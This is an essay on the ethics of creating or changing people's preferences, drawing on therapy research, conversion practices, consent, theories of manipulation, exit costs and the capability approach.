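Therapy may also change people in ways they never asked for. *A systematic review of personality trait change through intervention* (Roberts, Luo and colleagues, 2017) pooled 207 studies, mostly of therapy, and found that personality measures shifted by 0.37 standard deviations over an average of 24 weeks. Emotional stability changed most, followed by extraversion. Brent Roberts later wrote that most of the change seemed to happen in the first month and that it lasted well over a year.

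Most of these studies did not assign people to treatment at random, and small studies with striking results are more likely to be published. *Personality Change Through Arts Education* (Grosz, Lemp and colleagues, 2021) reports that in the randomized studies, correcting for this publication bias cuts the average effect to 0.13, which may be no effect at all. The effect on emotional stability remains 0.39, though the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.70. So therapy probably makes people calmer, but the evidence that it changes personality in general is much weaker.

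It seems to Roberts, from talking to clinicians, that few set out to change personality. Suppose a man asks for help with panic attacks and six months later likes parties and no longer wants the solitary job he used to love. He may be delighted, but he agreed only to treatment for panic. A therapist who knows this research could easily tell new patients that therapy may also change their tastes.

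### Brandt's test of rational desire

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the American philosopher Richard Brandt proposed a way to criticise desires without relying on anyone's values. He called it cognitive psychotherapy, though it is a thought experiment rather than a treatment. A person brings the relevant facts to mind vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments, without being swayed by anyone's praise, prestige, rewards, punishments or loaded language. For Brandt, a desire is rational if it would survive this process, no matter what the desire is for.

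Suppose a dog bit a man when he was four and he has disliked all dogs ever since. If he often reminded himself, as dogs walked past, how rarely they bite, his dislike might fade. If it did, the dislike would be irrational by Brandt's test, because it depended on treating one dog as typical of the rest. Motivational interviewing would not meet Brandt's conditions, because a counsellor's warm response when a client talks about changing is a small reward.

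The test appeals to therapists because it doesn't require them to decide how a patient should live. But a desire may survive the test because it is stubborn. A smoker could picture a diseased lung before every cigarette and still want to smoke, and Brandt would have to call his craving rational. *Brandt's Instrumentalism* argues that Brandt has separated psychologically healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational desires from irrational ones. The smoker's case suggests that the test may not do even that, since an unhealthy craving could pass it. A sensible desire might also fail. A woman who dwelt every day on vivid images of labour might stop wanting children without having learned anything that counts against having them.

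The philosopher David Velleman raised a further difficulty in 1988. The same facts can be presented vividly in different ways, such as in a film or a table of figures, and a desire might survive one presentation but not the other. The test then has no single answer, and a therapist could influence the result by choosing the presentation.

Brandt could reply that criticising a desire is pointless if no fact will change it, but the smoker criticises his own craving, which is why he asked for help. The test is more useful for identifying desires that a therapist shouldn't treat as settled, namely those the patient would lose once he understood the facts. These can include his desire to be rid of another desire.

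### Aversion therapy and conversion practices

From the 1950s to the 1970s, some doctors in Britain and the United States used aversion therapy to try to make gay men heterosexual. They showed a man pictures of other men and gave him electric shocks or a drug that made him vomit, hoping he would come to associate attraction with pain. Some of the men had asked for the treatment. The broader term "conversion practices" covers any attempt to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity, including by talk or prayer.

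A task force of the American Psychological Association concluded in 2009 that there was no sound evidence that efforts to change sexual orientation work, and some evidence that they cause harm, including depression and suicidal thoughts. In a national American survey that John Blosnich and colleagues published in 2020, gay, lesbian and bisexual adults who had gone through such efforts had about twice the odds of having considered suicide as those who hadn't, even after the researchers adjusted for childhood abuse and similar experiences. Surveys can't prove that the practices caused this, since people in greater distress may be more likely to seek them out or have relatives send them. But there is no comparable evidence of benefit.

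Aversion therapy for homosexuality was not acceptable even when men agreed to it. Doctors falsely told them that they were ill and could probably be cured. The men often wanted to change because they feared prison or losing their jobs and families. If they had known that they were healthy and that other gay men lived contentedly, they might well have stopped wanting the treatment, so Brandt's test gives the right answer in their case.

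Painful conditioning is not always wrong. Some drinkers choose to take disulfiram, a drug that makes them sick if they drink, and few people object. Alcohol damages the drinker's body and life. Doctors who used painful conditioning on gay men, by contrast, treated the patients as the problem, even though most of their suffering came from the law and other people's contempt.

The hardest case is a devout man who knows all this and still sincerely wants to be rid of his attraction to men. Learning more facts might not change his mind. A therapist can help him think about how to live with his faith, including whether to stay celibate, but she shouldn't offer him a treatment when she has no good reason to think it will work and some reason to think it will hurt him.

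American law has recently moved in favour of counsellors who offer conversion therapy. In March 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 in *Chiles v. Salazar*, a challenge to Colorado's ban on conversion therapy for minors. The Court held that the ban, as applied to a licensed counsellor's talk therapy, regulated speech based on viewpoint (Ex-Gay Watch, *Study Tracks Shift in State Conversion Therapy Laws After Chiles v. Salazar*, 2026). In July, Michigan agreed to stop enforcing its own ban (Pluta, *MI agrees not to enforce conversion therapy ban*, 2026). These decisions are about free speech, and it may still be wrong for a counsellor to say something to a teenager that the law protects.

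### The patient who does not want to want anything

The drinker has a second-order desire that his therapist can work with, but a severely depressed woman may have no such desire. She no longer cares about her garden or her friends, and she says no when her therapist asks whether she would like to care again. Alicia Meuret, who helped develop Positive Affect Treatment, distinguishes helpless people, who still want things to change, from hopeless people, who "don't believe anything will change".

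That description suggests one way to help. If the woman refuses because she thinks nothing could work, she is making a prediction that may be wrong. Her therapist can ask her to test it with a few short walks, which requires much less of her than wanting her old life back. Most patients are not in her position. SMU's *New study finds treating anhedonia yields better outcomes for depression and anxiety* reports that patients rank the return of positive emotion as their main goal. The trials also enrolled people seeking treatment, so they are a poor guide to what would help someone who isn't.

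She may instead believe that treatment would work and still not want it. Her therapist could appeal to her past self, who loved her garden two years ago, or to her future self, who would probably be glad of treatment. Pettigrew's method would give both some weight. But the same appeal would justify treating a monk who loved parties before he worked for years to want less. The monk, however, has a goal, is content and can explain what he gains by giving things up. The woman's indifference began with an illness that also dulls her ability to imagine enjoying anything, which is a good reason to trust her refusal less. That justifies patience and repeated offers of treatment, but forcing it on her needs stronger grounds, such as a serious risk that she will kill herself.

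### What a therapist owes beyond consent

A therapist needs more than honesty and goodwill, which are almost all a friend needs to talk someone out of drinking. She has private knowledge of her patient's fears and a method for changing him, and he usually can't judge whether she is using it well. *Training medical students in motivational interviewing using a blended learning approach* reports that Miller and Rollnick expect interviewers to avoid harm, do good, respect autonomy and act justly. Black and Forsberg argue that the method doesn't provide enough ethical guidance or protection, so a counsellor has to look beyond it to decide whether a particular use is permissible.

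The therapist therefore has to refuse some requests, however freely the patient makes them, such as the woman's request to lose her hunger. She needs training in what she offers and evidence that it works. She should also check whether the patient is getting better, and stop or change course if he isn't, even though she is paid for his visits. A salesman who used the same conversation to sell whisky would have no such duty to stop.

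## Consent, endorsement and truthfulness as tests

When a drinker sees an honest therapist, the drinker agrees to the treatment, hears the truth about it, and is usually glad if it works. Philosophers have used each of these features to judge whether it is legitimate to give someone a new preference. Each could be necessary for legitimacy, sufficient for it, or both.

| Test | As a necessary condition | As a sufficient condition |
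|---|---|---|
| Consent | Giving someone a preference wrongs her unless she agreed to it | It doesn't wrong her if she agreed to it |
| Endorsement | It wrongs her unless she approves of the preference afterwards | It doesn't wrong her if she approves |
| Truthfulness | It wrongs her if anyone deceives or manipulates her | It doesn't wrong her if nobody does |

### Agreeing to a value one does not yet understand

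Consent can't always be necessary to shape someone's tastes, because small children can't give it. Adults also change each other's tastes without asking. If a man plays jazz at breakfast until his wife loves it, he has hardly wronged her, though he should have stopped if she had asked. A consent requirement is easier to defend for powerful methods such as hypnosis, drugs and therapy.

Adults often have to consent before they can understand what they will come to value. Doctors face an extreme version of this problem with psychedelic drugs such as psilocybin, which researchers are testing alongside therapy. The drugs can change patients' values, and people who have taken them say words can't convey the experience. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, separates two purposes of consent. Consent permits what would otherwise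 be a trespass, such as surgery, and it helps a patient choose what suits her values. Jacobs thinks better-informed patients could give permission before taking the drug, but couldn't judge whether it suits their values, because the experience is transformative in Paul's sense.

A woman who takes up the piano at thirty faces a milder form of this problem. She can consent to her teacher shaping her taste, so he doesn't overstep by doing it. But her consent is poor evidence that a more musical life would suit her, because she can't yet tell.

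Villiger (2024), in *Giving Consent to the Ineffable*, replies that some patients know enough to consent because they know how bad their present lives are. A severely depressed woman can't imagine the drug's effects, but she knows she wants to escape her depression, and she can find out how often the treatment has helped or harmed people like her. In one analysis that Villiger cites, 57% of patients responded to it. This is a good argument for people in great distress, but it doesn't help a contented woman decide whether to learn to love opera. A cult recruiter could also use it on the lonely student, who badly wants to escape his present life.

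Wanting to change in some way also doesn't license every change. Villiger describes smokers who took a psychedelic to help them quit, many of whom later ranked quitting among the least important results. He infers that they had probably understood little of what the treatment would mean for them. They may have been delighted with the results, but they had asked for something else. As Jacobs points out, someone who consents to a treatment under one description hasn't necessarily consented to it under another. A man who asks his barber for something different hasn't agreed to a shaved head. The lonely student wanted company, and didn't thereby agree to lose his old friends. A vague request does give some latitude, so a teacher doesn't wrong a woman who asks for "some good music" if he chooses Bartók.

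A person whose preferences change gradually can agree again as she learns more. Villiger notes that people in psychotherapy or a new relationship can reconsider after each stage, whereas a single psychedelic session may change them irreversibly. After a term, the woman who took up the piano will understand much better what she is agreeing to. But the recruiter also works in stages. The student agrees to a dinner, then a weekend, then a room in the group's house, and each stage alters the values he uses to decide on the next. A young smoker may also agree to every cigarette, but she has the craving before she understands it, and she never agreed to risks that the firm concealed.

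### Frankfurt's hierarchy and the brainwashed convert

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt thought that people differ from most animals in caring which of their desires move them to act. He used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move one to act. An unwilling addict craves a drug but wants to act on his desire to abstain, while a willing addict is glad to act on the craving. The philosopher Scanlon explains that Frankfurt held the willing addict responsible for taking the drug but denied that he has free will, because it is only a coincidence that he acts on the desire he wants to act on.

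Robert Arrington applied a similar idea to advertising in 1982. Aylsworth reports in *Autonomy and Manipulation* that Arrington argued that a desire created by an advertisement is a person's own if he accepts it, and that Arrington himself often bought the same products again without regret. Crisp replied that most people have a second-order desire not to be manipulated without their knowledge, and a desire created in this way always conflicts with it. Richard Lippke had the deeper worry that people may approve of wanting to buy things because advertisers have persuaded them that buying things will make them happy.

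Endorsement is also too strict to be a necessary condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) notes that "identifying" with a desire can mean either admitting that one has it or approving of it. Even a reluctant addict can admit to his craving, so admission is too weak a test. Requiring approval is too strict, because people have many traits that are plainly their own but that they don't approve of. A pianist may wish at forty that he cared less about music and more about his pension, but his teacher didn't wrong him by teaching him to love music.

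Frankfurt's account also faces a regress. If a first-order desire needs the approval of a second-order desire, we can ask what approves the second-order desire, since it is only another desire, and so on without end. Frankfurt answered that a person can stop the series by committing decisively to one of her desires. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that this was arbitrary, because it merely rules out asking the next question. Peeters recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt later admitted his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". Frankfurt then proposed that it is enough for a person to be satisfied with a desire, without any restless wish to change it. The philosopher Taylor argues that this fails too, because it still depends on the person's own attitudes to her desires.

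A person's approval of their own desires may itself result from tampering. Suppose kidnappers keep a woman alone and short of sleep until she adores their leader and is glad that she does. She also approves of being glad, and so on at every higher level. Hyun (1999), in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity*, argues that higher-order desires can never guarantee that a choice is a person's own, because they may themselves come from indoctrination.

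Frankfurt accepted this consequence, at least for moral responsibility. Mele's *Moral Responsibility* (2025) quotes him as writing that if someone is wholeheartedly behind what he does, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt added that the person's desires must fit together reasonably well.

If Frankfurt was right about responsibility, the woman may be responsible for what she now does for the leader, and other people may have no right to change her back by force. But the kidnappers still wronged her during those weeks. Similarly, the student's sincere approval is a reason not to drag him out of the cult, but it can't excuse the recruiter for how he produced it.

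### Christman and Mele on how a desire arose

The philosopher John Christman concluded that we have to look at how a desire developed. In 1991 he proposed three conditions under which a person is autonomous with respect to a desire, meaning roughly that the desire is her own.

1. She did not resist its development when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
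2. Her lack of resistance did not depend on anything that inhibits self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

The second half of the first condition matters because people seldom notice a taste forming. A smoker who had known what the firm was hiding, and how it chose its advertisements, would probably have resisted. Aylsworth contrasts this case with that of Samantha, who has tried everything to stop smoking and finally asks a hypnotist for help. Even if the hypnotist succeeds by playing on an unconscious fear, she may accept the method, so her new desire can still be her own. Aylsworth suggests that a brainwashed cult follower might fail the third condition.

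The piano pupil fits less neatly, because he resisted at eight. Aylsworth doubts that young children can reflect in the way Christman requires. If they can't, we can't use the account to judge whether the lessons were legitimate. Christman's later version, quoted in Quante's *Autonomous by default* (2012), suits the boy better. It requires that a person would not feel alienated from a trait if she reflected at length on how she came to have it, and that she could fit it into an acceptable story of her life. At fifteen the pupil can do this, even if he remembers hating scales.

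Quante objects that Christman doesn't make clear how much alienation is too much. If only deep alienation counts, the condition is too weak, because it excludes only people who can no longer present a settled sense of themselves. If any alienation counts, the condition is about as demanding as the wholehearted approval that Christman wanted to avoid requiring. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, noted a gap in the earlier version, which required rationality only when a person reflects on how the desire developed. A man might join a group after sober thought and lose his judgement later. Christman told Mele that he also meant to require minimal rationality in the present.

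Both versions also need an independent account of what distorts reflection. Isolation and lack of sleep clearly do. A mother's love may too, if her son is too afraid of hurting her to think freely about the faith they share. Yet few people would say that his faith isn't his own. So we need some idea of which influences are fair before we can use Christman's account.

Alfred Mele's own condition is narrower. In an example that Cyr, in *Review of Alfred Mele’s Manipulated Agents*, describes, Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. Overnight, manipulators give her a killer's values, and the next day she commits a murder. Mele thinks she isn't responsible for it. In general, he holds that a person isn't responsible for an act if all of the following are true:

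1. For years, her values kept her from even wanting to do such a thing.
2. She was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically changed them and made the act attractive.
4. Either she now can't bring herself to refrain, or only the implanted values enable her to.

This condition rules out one kind of history without requiring any other. Mele requires no particular history because he can't exclude the possibility of a being who comes into existence fully formed and is responsible for its first act. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Manipulated Agents* raises a general worry about basing definitions on readers' intuitions, and examples like Sally's make that worry hard to dismiss.

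Few real cases resemble Sally's. The recruiter takes a year to change the student, and the young smoker may never have had firm values about cigarettes, so neither case clearly meets Mele's conditions. The recruiter and the firm may still have done wrong, because Mele never claimed that manipulation is harmless whenever the manipulated person remains responsible.

Parents raise a different problem, because a small child has no long-standing values for them to replace. Mele imagines manipulators who make a kind little boy nasty overnight. He thinks it would be unfair to blame the boy for what he does next, even though the boy was not yet morally responsible for anything that had made him kind. Michael McKenna objects that children get their first values by luck anyway. In his view, what matters at that age is what the values are, since some are so bad that they impair a child's capacity for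 moral judgement. If he is right, knowing how a child got a value isn't enough to distinguish good parents from the bandits who raised their son to rob.

### Must exposure and habit count as manipulation?

The simplest test of truthfulness is whether anyone lied. The cigarette firm fails this test if deliberate concealment counts as lying. But the recruiter would pass if he believed everything he told the student, and a firm that printed every risk on the packet would pass even if it relied on nicotine to keep people smoking. The test is therefore better if it also rules out manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most accounts of manipulation by whether they define it as bypassing reason, as trickery or as pressure.

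Defining manipulation as any influence that bypasses reason is far too broad. It would include serving spinach ten times and making a boy practise until he enjoys it. It would also include dressing well for a job interview, which is an attempt to influence people without giving them much of a reason, but which few would call manipulation. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose defining it more narrowly, as influence that a person isn't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This covers a shop that secretly varies its music to change what customers like, but not nagging, which everyone notices and many people consider manipulative.

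On the trickery account, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or some other faulty state of mind. Claudia Mills says manipulators offer bad reasons disguised as good ones. A poster that presents smoking as a sign of independence offers such a reason, since nicotine will soon make the smoker less independent. A parent who serves spinach again offers no bad reason, unless she promises that it will give the child extraordinary strength. A music teacher who plays a quartet eight times isn't tricking her pupils either, but she would be if she knew about the mere exposure effect and told them that their growing fondness proved the quartet was great.

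Pressure covers the cases in which nobody hides anything. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor will be upset if he doesn't, although he isn't convinced that he should. The recruiter can do the same by being warm when the student comes to the rituals and cold when he stays away. The piano pupil's parents also put pressure on him, and it would be hard to raise a child without any, but they should not make their affection depend on his scales.

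No account of manipulation easily covers every example, and some philosophers think it can't be defined. Michael Klenk's proposal is the most useful for exposure and habit. He thinks manipulators don't care whether their methods show people reasons to do what the manipulators want. Repetition can show someone such reasons. A child who has eaten spinach ten times knows what it tastes like, and a pupil who has played a piece for a month may hear how it fits together, but someone who sees a cigarette poster a hundred times learns almost nothing about smoking. Repetition alone produces some of the liking in all these cases, but the parent and the teacher also give the learner something to judge for herself.

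So exposure and habit need not be manipulation, even though neither is an argument. But parents can't justify using them merely by saying that some influence is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a man on a crowded train who deliberately shoves a rival for a job out of the door. He can't defend himself by saying that passengers were bound to bump into each other. Similarly, parents have to serve the child something, but they still need a good reason if they choose spinach in order to change what she likes.

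### Would it work if she knew?

Alan Strudler thought an influence is manipulative if it works only because the person doesn't know how it works. This suggests a publicity test, in which we ask whether the influence would still work if someone fully explained it to the person.

The piano teacher can tell her pupil that practice is dull at first and that most people enjoy it more once they can play, and the lessons will work just as well. A parent can't explain repeated exposure to a toddler, but she could to an older child, who would probably still get used to spinach. The recruiter would have more trouble recruiting a student if he said, "We will be your friends while you keep coming, and we will gradually separate you from anyone who might talk you out of it." The explanation has to come before the change, because a year later the student may see the same plan as loving.

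An influence can pass the publicity test and still be wrong. A cigarette advertisement that explained which insecurity it was aimed at would probably sell less, but understanding how nicotine works does not make it less addictive. Nagging and peer pressure can also work on people who know what is happening.

An influence can also fail the test and be harmless. Samantha's hypnotist might not succeed if he told her which fear he was using, but she has agreed not to be told. A listener might stop liking a song if she learned that she liked it only because she had heard it so often, but the friend who often played it at dinner has not wronged her. So we also need to ask whether the person being influenced would object if she found out. If telling her would stop the method from working only because she would refuse to go along with it, the person using it is getting around her refusal.

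### Motive and profit

The piano teacher and the cigarette firm both profit from the tastes they create, so profit alone doesn't make creating a taste wrong. The recruiter may earn nothing and give up his evenings because he sincerely believes he is saving a lonely student, but his good intentions don't excuse isolating him from his friends.

Aylsworth thinks most consumers would not accept an advertiser's profit as a good reason to manipulate their desires. He is surely right, but the objection is to manipulating people for money, and people can also make money by teaching honestly. He allows that an advertiser might profit from manipulating someone towards a goal of her own. In his example, Ricardo tells a news site that he wants to read a wider range of views, and the site gets him to do so by subtly suggesting that it will make him sexier. When Ricardo learns of this, he may be grateful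 or furious. He chose the goal but not the method, and the site could easily have asked him about both.

Motive matters mainly because it affects what someone will do when honesty stops working. Mills says that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers", so a bad reason will do as well as a good one if it moves the person. A good teacher who discovers that her pupil would be happier playing football will say so, even though she loses the fee, whereas a firm that cares only about sales will say anything that increases them. Manipulation doesn't require an intent to harm. Marcia Baron argues that people can manipulate others simply by being determined to get their way and reckless about how they do it.

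Good intentions don't always make a way of teaching legitimate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a teacher who manipulates a student into taking a class that opens up new careers and makes her better at examining her own life. He has probably increased her autonomy overall, but it would still have been better to persuade her honestly. Sarah Buss, who is more tolerant of manipulation, argues that much of it is benign and that courtship often involves some. Her argument makes it hard to condemn every small trick, but people who are courting usually expect some manipulation and can leave, which isn't true of a teacher's pupil or a recruiter's target.

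### Failures that condemn and failures that call for safeguards

Some failures make an influencer's conduct wrong even if the person influenced later approves of it. One is lying about or hiding facts that would probably have changed her decision, as the cigarette firm did with the risks. Another is damaging her ability to judge, as the recruiter does if he keeps the student short of sleep and away from friends. A third is continuing after a competent adult has clearly refused. There may be exceptions in extreme emergencies, but they would not cover creating a taste for cigarettes.

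Failing one of the other tests doesn't settle whether an influence is legitimate. Parents who create a taste in a child too young to consent need a good reason for it and should give her more say as she grows. If an adult consents without understanding what she may come to value, her teacher should describe the likely changes and ask for her consent again as they happen. An influence she doesn't notice may be harmless, but whoever uses it should be willing to explain it when she asks. If a seller profits from the new taste, someone without a stake in the sale should check the seller's claims. If she later rejects the taste, that is a reason to re-examine how she acquired it, though her teacher may have done nothing wrong.

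A tobacco firm could reform by selling only to adults, printing every risk in large type and dropping its posters about independence. It would no longer deceive anyone, but it could still predict that many customers would come to hate the craving it sold them. Their consent doesn't relieve the firm of responsibility for that, and it should at least help them quit. The recruiter could reform more completely. If he told the student everything at the first dinner, let him sleep and encouraged him to keep his old friends, he would be doing much the same as an ordinary parish priest.

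## Reversibility, exit and capability expansion as tests

Even if the recruiter told the student everything and left his friendships alone, the student might decide five years later that joining was a mistake. He might then want to stop caring about the ritual, stop taking part in it, or leave the group. People who call a change of taste "reversible" often don't distinguish between these. Someone can stop acting on a preference without losing it, as when a woman who gave up cigarettes ten years ago still wants one after dinner. A priest may lose his faith but keep saying Mass because the Church provides his house.

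| | Losing the preference | No longer acting on it | Leaving whoever shaped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piano pupil at fifteen | Unlikely soon | Easy, if his parents agree | Easy to leave his teacher, hard to leave his parents |
| Smoker | Slow, and cravings can return | Hard | Easy, since other firms sell cigarettes |
| Student in the cult | Possible, but harder without outside company | Hard while he lives in the group's house | May cost him his home and every friend |
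| Listener with the music feed | Likely, since her taste keeps drifting | Easy | Easy |

The smoker can walk away from the firm that got her started and buy from its rival, which does her no good at all.

### Changes that cannot be undone

A similar confusion arises in medicine. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons put electrodes in a patient's brain, and many doctors prefer this to destroying brain tissue because they can switch the current off. Pugh (2019), in *No going back*, separates changes that merely don't last from changes that a person can control. Most tastes are of the first kind. A teenager will probably lose interest in a band, but she can't choose when.

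It can be legitimate to give someone a preference she can't later lose. Otherwise it would be wrong to teach children to read, because a literate adult can't look at a street sign and see only shapes. Reading is an ability, but it brings new wants with it. The American philosopher John Dewey, in *Experience & Education* (1938), observed that a child who learns to speak has "a new facility and new desire", and that learning to read similarly opens up a new environment. A trained ear is just as hard to lose, and a piano pupil may go on hearing wrong notes for the rest of his life.

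Pugh points out that minor surgery leaves a permanent scar and an amputation permanently removes a limb, yet nobody thinks the two are equally serious. Permanence makes a harm worse, but it also makes a benefit better, so the fact that literacy lasts is no objection to it. But because a lasting mistake does more harm, someone about to create a lifelong taste should be surer that it is a good one than someone lending a friend a novel.

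A lasting change is easier to justify if it sets in slowly. Pugh describes patients who kept some of the benefit of brain stimulation after it ended, possibly because their brains had reorganised. They had received it for more than four and a half years, and an earlier study found no similar effect after six months, so patients had plenty of time to stop before the effect became lasting. Likewise, a pupil who gives up the piano after a term has hardly changed.

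A rule that required only reversibility would also permit too much. A toy company could sell children sealed packets of collectable figures, make one figure very rare, and pay popular classmates to show theirs off. The children would spend their pocket money on the figures and lose interest by summer, as the company planned. The rule would allow this because the preference went away.

### The cost of leaving

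Exit is a better test. A person should be able to stop acting on a new preference, and to leave the people who shaped it, without unreasonable hardship. Literacy passes easily, because a reader who loses interest in novels can stop reading them. But a smoker who quits sleeps badly and becomes irritable, and may go through this several times before she succeeds.

Some people lose their whole social world when they leave a community. Ben-Porath (2010), in *Exit Rights and Entrance Paths*, describes young men who left the Fundamentalist Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-Day Saints, a polygamous American sect. The leader, Warren Jeffs, sent some of them away because polygamy required fewer young men than young women. Even many of those who chose to go ended up unemployed or abusing drugs or alcohol. She thinks their example may have discouraged other boys from leaving.

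Ben-Porath concludes that a right to leave means little on its own. Some liberals would make such groups change their property rules, or require schools to teach children to think independently. She objects that this can destroy a way of life that other members value. She would rather help adults who leave to find work, leisure and a place in civic life, much as a country may do for immigrants. If she is right, the student's parents might do more for his freedom by keeping his room ready than by arguing with him about theology. However, someone who left school at ten would have to wait until adulthood for this help.

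A test that required leaving to involve no loss would rule out most things worth joining. Ben-Porath cites the political theorist Jacob Levy's view that a culture with no cost of exit can't be considered a culture. A woman who gives up her choir will miss the other singers because they were good company. If the conductor told them to stop speaking to her, he would be adding a penalty to keep people in, which would count against him. Nicotine withdrawal is closer to the conductor's order, because it doesn't benefit the smoker and the tobacco company profits from it.

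Training is harder to judge. A gymnast who has practised for four hours a day since she was six can stop at sixteen. The hours are gone whether she stops or not, so they aren't in themselves a reason to continue. But she would start anything else ten years behind, perhaps with no friends outside the gym. Her coach can make stopping easier by leaving her time for school and other friends.

Exit is of little use to someone who no longer wants to leave. Suppose the cult offers to pay the student's train fare home whenever he asks. He never asks, because by now he thinks his old friends are shallow. If the recruiter made him think so, the offer hardly excuses the recruiter. It would be better to send the student home for a month early on, before his values have changed much. If he came back after living among people who disagreed with him, his choice would mean more. But the pianist doesn't want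 to leave music either, and nobody thinks he is trapped. Being able to leave protects people who come to regret a change, but when someone doesn't regret it, we have to look at what the change has done to them.

### What a new taste lets a person do

The Indian economist Amartya Sen met a similar difficulty when he studied poverty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sen's Capability Approach* explains that people get used to hardship, and someone who is very ill may sincerely say her health is fine. Sen therefore thought satisfaction was a poor measure of how well people live. He thought possessions were a poor measure too, because someone without legs can't use a bicycle to get around.

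Sen proposed looking at what people can actually do and be. A functioning is something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and a capability is a real opportunity to achieve a functioning. A fasting person and a starving person may be equally thin, but only the fasting person could choose to eat. *Development as Freedom* (Sen, 1999) described development as "a process of expanding the real freedoms that people enjoy".

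The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum developed her own version. In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), she defined essential capabilities as "the combination of internal formation with external possibility". A girl who lives beside a library but can't read has the external possibility but lacks the internal formation, which a teacher can supply. Nussbaum (2014) adds that people who have capabilities are less likely to lower their hopes to fit their circumstances.

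Sen and Nussbaum used capabilities mainly to judge societies. Applied to tastes, the idea would make a new preference legitimate if acquiring it expands what the person can understand, do and choose. Literacy passes this test, although a reader can no longer see print as meaningless marks. Sen argued that ending malaria in a region makes people freer even though it removes the "option" of living with malaria, whereas a tenth brand of washing powder adds an option but hardly any freedom. So we can't measure the expansion by counting options, which is also a problem for mathematical versions of the idea, such as the measure computer scientists call empowerment.

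Capability expansion is neither sufficient nor necessary for legitimacy. Kidnappers wrong their hostage even if they expand what she can do by teaching her Russian, and a father who gets his son to like olives wrongs nobody, although he adds almost nothing to what the boy can do. The capability test can't replace honesty or consent, but it is useful for judging tastes that take up much of a person's life.

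### Dewey's burglar

Dewey proposed judging such tastes by what they lead to. He called an experience "miseducative" if it arrests or distorts the growth of further experience. Drill may make a pupil quick at sums but narrow the range of his later experience. An enjoyable lesson may make him careless. A string of lively but unconnected experiences may leave him scatterbrained, and hearing sixty songs a day in no particular order could do the same to a listener.

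Dewey had earlier identified education with growth, and critics objected that a burglar also grows by becoming better at burglary. He replied that what matters is whether growth in this direction helps or hinders growth in general, but he left readers to decide which was true of the burglar.

The answer is less obvious than Dewey implied. Most burglars probably do cut themselves off, since they have to hide what they do and may spend years in prison. But a gifted one might learn about alarms, architecture and antique silver, and grow more than the clerk whose house he robs. His career is wrong mainly because of what it does to the clerk. Dewey could have said so, because in the same chapter he defends democracy on the ground that it gives more people a better quality of experience. Burglary would be wrong on that ground too, but we still couldn't tell whether the man who taught the burglar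 had wronged him. Dewey's growth criterion is more useful there, because someone who trains a boy only to steal wrongs him by shutting him out of most other lives.

Yet every serious pursuit closes off others, as the ten years of violin did. Dewey acknowledged that someone who becomes a lawyer or a doctor grows relatively immune to things that would otherwise have interested him, but he gave no rule for deciding how much loss is too much.

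### Rawls's Aristotelian Principle

The Aristotelian Principle in Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1999) gives a reason to expect that people will usually enjoy what they have learned to do. It holds that, other things equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more when the abilities are more developed or the activity is more complex. For example, someone who can play both chess and checkers will generally prefer chess.

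Rawls described chains of activities in which each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some others. People tend to move up a chain, and what they used to enjoy begins to bore them. They stop when the strain of further practice outweighs the extra enjoyment, or when they need the time for something they prefer. For these reasons hardly anyone makes an art of lacing shoes, though a prisoner with little else to do might.

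If Rawls's Aristotelian Principle is right, a teacher who develops a pupil's abilities will usually give him new pleasures as well. Rawls offered little evidence for it, mainly everyday observation, the play of children and animals, and a guess about evolution. He also called it a tendency that other motives can override. For example, many people who can do algebra spend their evenings on easy crosswords.

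The principle also does not favour one chain over another, since even safe-cracking has its levels. Rawls imagined an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares. He accepted that if nobody could change the man's nature, counting grass would be good for him. That seems humane, but it would be a poor excuse for a tutor who had made him like that. If the tutor had taken a curious boy and trained him until only grass gave him pleasure, the boy would have lost nearly everything else he might have enjoyed. The capability test accounts for this loss, which we would miss if we considered only the man's present enjoyment.

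### Monks, gymnasts, wine and poker

A man who enters a monastery at twenty-five gives up marriage, property and most travel. Like the person who fasts, he still has these opportunities as long as he can leave. Catholic orders make novices wait several years before final vows, so he has time to find out what he is choosing. He may learn to do things that few people can, such as sitting in silence for an hour without getting bored. After thirty years, however, he may have no savings, trade or friends outside, which would make his freedom to leave mostly formal. His order could make leaving more practical by supporting monks who go.

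How we judge a gymnast's training depends on when we judge it. At eighteen she can do what almost nobody else can, but at thirty she may have bad knees and no qualifications. The judgment also depends on other people. The philosopher Ingrid Robeyns reports Kaushik Basu's argument that what matters is whether a capability is truly available to someone given the choices other people make. A coach may truthfully tell each of forty girls that she could make a national team of five, but at least thirty-five of them won't. To justify the training, he needs reasons that also hold for those thirty-five, such as strength, friendship and a sport they love, and he has to leave them time for an education.

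In 1981 the philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed a man who deliberately acquires expensive tastes, and doubted that society owed him extra money to make him as satisfied as everyone else. We can also ask whether giving someone an expensive taste does them a favour. Suppose a woman has £40 a month for wine and enjoys £8 bottles, so she has five good evenings a month. A friend trains her palate until she enjoys only £40 bottles. She now understands wine better but has only one good evening a month. If she had learned to enjoy the better wine and still enjoyed the cheaper one, her friend would simply have added to her life.

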